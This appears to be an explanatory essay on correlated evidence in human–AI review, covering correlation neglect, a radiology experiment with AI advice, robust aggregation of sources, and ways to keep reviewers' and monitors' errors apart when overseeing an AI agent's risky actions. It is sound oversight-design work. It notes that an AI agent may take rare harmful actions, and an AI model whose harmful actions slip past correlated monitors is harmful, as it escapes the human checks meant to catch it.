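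Shared evidence also matters if the designer acts on the first verdict to arrive. *Correlated Information Reduces Accuracy of Pioneering Decision-Makers* (Stickler, Ott and colleagues, 2023) models people who gather evidence piece by piece and decide once they are sure enough. They don't communicate, but some of their observations are the same. Although everyone requires the same degree of certainty, the first person to decide is less accurate than someone working alone, and early decisions can be up to 20% less accurate than late ones. If the others are still undecided, their private observations probably contradict the shared evidence that convinced the first person. A majority vote among the early deciders helps only a little. The model is highly idealised, but it gives a designer a reason to wait for the second verdict even when the first reviewer is confident.

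### Counting the same evidence twice

A reviewer and an AI system can also share evidence, and the reviewer then has to judge how much the AI's opinion adds to her own. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a disease that affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of the patients who have it and wrongly flag 1% of those who don't. If only the doctor's or only the AI's result is known, a flag means a 6.5% chance of disease. If both flag a patient and their errors are independent, the chance is 83%.

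Now suppose they always flag the same patients because they rely on the same test result. The second flag adds nothing, and the chance of disease is still 6.5%. A doctor who treats the flags as independent overestimates the risk almost thirteenfold. This mistake is called correlation neglect, and Amin and colleagues cite experiments by Enke and Zimmermann in which people systematically made it. Harmful actions by an AI agent may be about as rare as the disease, so a reviewer and a monitor that read the same log could similarly mislead anyone who treats their flags as independent.

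The model in the paper shows when such a reviewer should get AI advice at all. She estimates an unknown quantity, such as the damage an action would do, and wants a low squared error. Evidence is measured by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. What everyone knows beforehand has precision τ₀, the reviewer's own evidence has precision τ_H and the AI's has precision τ_A. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the reviewer already has. A reviewer who treats all of the AI's evidence as new has an expected error of

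1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The first term is the error she would have if all the AI's evidence were new, and the second is the error that overlap adds. Her error without the AI is 1/(τ₀ + τ_H), and the AI's error without her is 1/(τ₀ + τ_A).

Comparing these errors gives three patterns:

- If λ is below 1/2, AI advice always improves on the reviewer's own judgement. Once the AI is accurate enough, it does better still without her.
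- If λ is above 1/2 but below 1/2 + τ_H/(2(τ₀ + τ_H)), a weak AI makes her worse. Its advice helps once τ_A exceeds (2λ − 1)(τ₀ + τ_H), and a strong enough AI again does better alone.
- If λ is higher than that, giving her advice is never the best choice. The designer should rely on the reviewer alone until the AI is more accurate than she is, and then on the AI alone.

For example, suppose that τ₀ and τ_H are both 1 and that the reviewer already has two-thirds of the AI's evidence. The expected errors are:

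| AI precision | Reviewer alone | AI alone | Reviewer with advice, double-counting | Reviewer with advice, no double-counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.769 | 0.510 | 0.491 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.488 | 0.462 |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.456 | 0.415 |

The weak AI's advice does harm, the middling AI's advice helps, and the strong AI should decide alone. A reviewer who never double-counted would benefit from all three AIs' advice and would do slightly better than the strong AI alone. Automation is therefore the best choice in this model only because the reviewer double-counts.

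Better AI doesn't necessarily reduce the overlap. If an AI system draws its evidence at random from a fixed pool, such as the agent's log, the share of that evidence the reviewer already knows stays about the same as the system takes in more. Overlap changes when the AI gets a new source or the reviewer looks at something else. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually wins if AI keeps improving and people never learn to use it better. Whether people learn is an empirical question outside the model, and they leave measuring λ in real workplaces to later research.

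### Radiologists and an AI that read the same X-rays

In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. Depending on the experimental condition, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with an AI system's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI used. For each possible abnormality, the radiologists gave a probability and said whether they recommended treatment or follow-up.

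The researchers ran the experiment in three ways. In one, 159 radiologists saw each patient only once. In another, 33 assessed the same 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier answers. In the third, the remaining 35 assessed 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The researchers measured accuracy against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because many of these conditions have no definitive test. The results held when they set the standard in several other ways.

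The AI alone agreed with the specialists more closely than 78% of the radiologists did. Seeing the AI's probabilities led the radiologists to move their own about 18% closer, but their average accuracy did not improve significantly, and they took about 4% longer. The clinical history, which gave them information the AI lacked, reduced their average error by 4%.

On average, the gains and losses cancelled out. When the AI predicted with high confidence that an abnormality was absent, seeing its prediction made radiologists more accurate. When its prediction was in the uncertain middle range, seeing it made them less accurate and led to more wrong decisions. Radiologists who were unsure on their own did better with the AI, while those who had been confident that nothing was wrong did worse.

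An uncertain prediction can mislead a reviewer who has seen the same information, as in this invented case. An abnormality is present in 10% of patients. A radiologist has studied a patient's X-ray and puts the risk at 5%. The AI's prediction, based only on the same X-ray, is 40%. Going from the usual 10% to 40% multiplies the odds by six. If she treats the prediction as independent of what she saw, she multiplies her own odds by six and raises her estimate from 5% to 24%. If she had already taken everything useful from the X-ray, she should have stayed at 5%.

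Agarwal and colleagues compared several models of how the radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own reading. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction as independent of their own reading. The second mistake can explain the harm, because ignoring the information the two opinions share can push a radiologist past the right answer. The first can't, because a radiologist who only gives the AI too little weight still moves part of the way towards the right answer, so any change the AI makes to her decision is an improvement.

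Given these mistakes, most cases are best decided by the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few by a radiologist who has seen the AI's prediction. This result agrees with Amin and colleagues' model but doesn't independently support it, because they cite an earlier version of the experiment as a reason to assume correlation neglect.

The data are also getting old. *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, 2023), one of the experiment's two public registrations, lists the trial dates as January to May 2022, and the AI system was published in 2019. A current system would probably be more accurate, though it would still read the same X-ray as the radiologist. Greater accuracy could make the system's advice more useful or make it better to let the system decide alone.

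### When nobody knows the correlation

A designer often knows roughly how reliable each source is but not how often the sources err together. In *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2026) look for the strategy with the best result under the worst possible correlation. When there are two possible truths, such as harmful or harmless, and two possible actions, such as block or approve, that strategy is to use the single best source and ignore the rest.

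Their example is a treatment for Covid. A patient is equally likely to have Covid or flu, and treatment is worth 30 for Covid and −20 for flu. Of Covid patients, 90% have a cough and 50% have a fever. Of flu patients, 50% have a cough and 90% have a fever. Treating everyone with a cough is worth

½ × (0.9 × 30 − 0.5 × 20) = 8.5

per patient, whatever the correlation between the symptoms. Treating everyone without a fever is worth 6.5.

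No rule that uses both fever and cough guarantees more than 8.5. If the symptoms were independent within each disease, the best rule would be to treat everyone except patients with a fever and no cough, which would be worth 8.75. But depending on the true correlation, that rule can be worth anything from 7.5 to 10.

The proof starts from the two probabilities that determine a rule's value, the probability that a Covid patient is treated and the probability that a flu patient is treated. Each symptom on its own makes certain pairs of these probabilities achievable. Under the worst correlation, using both symptoms adds only mixtures of these pairs. Because the value is a weighted sum of the two probabilities, a mixture's value can't exceed that of the best pair in it.

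The same reasoning applies to two reviewers who each miss 20% of harmful cases and wrongly block 5% of harmless ones. If either can block a case, they do worst when they miss the same harmful cases but wrongly block different harmless ones. They then catch 80% of harmful cases, the same as one reviewer, but wrongly block 10% of harmless ones, twice as many. If both must agree to block, they do worst when they miss different harmful cases but wrongly block the same harmless ones. They then catch only 60% of harmful cases and still wrongly block 5% of harmless ones, which is also worse than using one reviewer.

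This is a very cautious standard. The evidence on coinciding errors gives no reason to expect the worst case, and a designer with a usable estimate of ρ should act on it. Knowing only that two reviewers worked from the same log is not enough to estimate ρ, because de Oliveira and colleagues show that a common origin is compatible with any correlation. A designer who has measured how a particular pair of reviewers errs together can treat the pair as one source and compare it with the others.

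With more than two actions, the safest strategy may use several sources. If there are only two possible truths, the number of sources it needs is at most the number of actions minus one. Suppose there is also a treatment for flu, worth 30 if the patient has flu and −20 if they have Covid. Using cough to decide on the Covid treatment and fever to decide on the flu treatment guarantees 17, while either symptom alone guarantees 15. Now add a third symptom, headache, which 72% of Covid patients and 28% of flu patients have. Headache alone guarantees 16, more than cough or fever alone, but the safest strategy ignores it because cough is better for deciding on the Covid treatment and fever is better for deciding on the flu treatment. Similarly, if a reviewer can approve, hold or block an action, the designer might use one source to choose between approving and holding, and another to choose between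 holding and blocking.

With three or more possible truths, combining sources can be worthwhile even for a choice between two options. In an example adapted from the paper, an action is equally likely to steal data, delete data or do no harm. Blocking is worth 1 if the action is harmful and −0.9 if it is harmless. One reviewer can tell only whether the action steals data, and the other only whether it deletes data. Each would always block if she worked alone. Even a reviewer who has ruled out theft thinks deletion is as likely as no harm, so blocking is slightly better than approving. The designer therefore always sees "block" twice if they pass on only their verdicts. But if they pass on what they found, he can approve the action when both have ruled out their kind of harm. Passing on only verdicts can thus lose information that is useful in combination, although it never lowers the guarantee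 when there are only two possible truths.

When there are only two possible truths, there is always a safest strategy that never goes beyond the most drastic action any source recommends. A person who ignores the correlation between sources may do the opposite and treat two moderate warnings from the same log as an emergency.

### Keeping errors apart

The most direct remedy is to give reviewers different evidence. In the worked example, moving the second reader from the summary to the full record cuts misses from 8.9% to 4.3%, but the full record takes longer to read. Suppose a summary takes two minutes and a full record takes six. For the invented agent's 50 riskiest actions, 14 of which are harmful, the change adds 200 minutes of reading a day and catches about 0.65 more harmful actions. In the same 200 minutes, the second reader could read summaries of the 100 actions ranked 101 to 200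 and catch about 1.7 harmful actions, if nobody has read those yet. The designer should have those actions reviewed first and vary the evidence afterwards.

The evidence for this remedy is indirect. The clinical history, which the AI lacked, helped the radiologists, but the AI's reading of an X-ray they could already see did not help them on average. Amin and colleagues suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss instead of what they already know. Moehring makes a similar proposal in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), an interview about the radiology experiment.

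In the model, if the AI in the table passed on only the evidence that the reviewer didn't have, her error would be 0.476, 0.435 or 0.405, depending on the AI's precision. Each figure is lower than any other in its row because she would have nothing to double-count. But the designer would have to know what the reviewer has read and understood. Changing the format of shared information isn't enough to prevent shared errors either. Coding agents that wrote the same program in different languages still failed together because of hard parts of the shared specification.

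Another remedy is to have the reviewer record her own judgement before she sees the AI's. If she records it only afterwards and both are wrong in the same way, we can't tell whether she copied the error or would have made it anyway. The same is true of two human reviewers. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as their hospital system introduced a program that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned when the program was right, or stopped checking, and agreement rates alone don't show which.

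Recording a private judgement first doesn't stop double-counting if the reviewer then revises it herself. In the radiology experiment, the evidence that the AI harmed confident radiologists comes partly from the group who recorded an opinion before seeing its prediction. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) examines seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's output and then made a final decision. Because all seven used this order, they can't show whether it works better than showing the AI's output first.

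The designer may get better results by having a formula combine the two opinions. Agarwal and colleagues fitted one to the radiologists' private assessments and the AI's predictions. They measured accuracy as the chance that a patient with an abnormality gets a higher score than a patient without one. The AI alone scored 0.85, better than 78% of radiologists, and the formula scored 0.88, better than 86%. The formula might be less accurate on new patients, and people who know that a formula will adjust their answers may start to answer differently.

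A private judgement requires a reviewer to read every case sent for review in full, so the AI's view can't shorten the reading. This would have added little time in the radiology experiment, where the AI saved none, but it could add a lot where reviewers now skim the cases that a monitor labels safe. A private judgement also can't correct for a fact that a shared summary omits.

Giving each reviewer a separately produced summary can reduce these shared errors without adding to anyone's reading. Suppose two programs each omit the decisive fact 8% of the time, and each reviewer gets a different program's summary. If the omissions are independent, the pair misses 3.0% of harmful cases, which is fewer than when one reviewer reads a summary and the other reads the full record. If both programs always omit the same facts, the pair misses 8.9%, the same as when both reviewers read one summary.

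The result therefore depends on how often the two programs omit the same facts, and AI models often make the same mistakes. If the programs' omissions had a correlation of 0.39, the average that Kohli found between models' errors on a different task, the pair would miss 5.3%. That is still less than with two full records, and the reading takes a third of the time. Separate summaries beat one summary and one full record only if the second program omits fewer than about 29% of the facts that the first omits.

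A designer can estimate this without using much of the reviewers' time by running both programs on past cases whose decisive facts he already knows. In 1,000 such cases, both summaries would omit the decisive fact about 6 times if the omissions were independent, 35 times if their correlation were 0.39, and 80 times if the programs always omitted it together.
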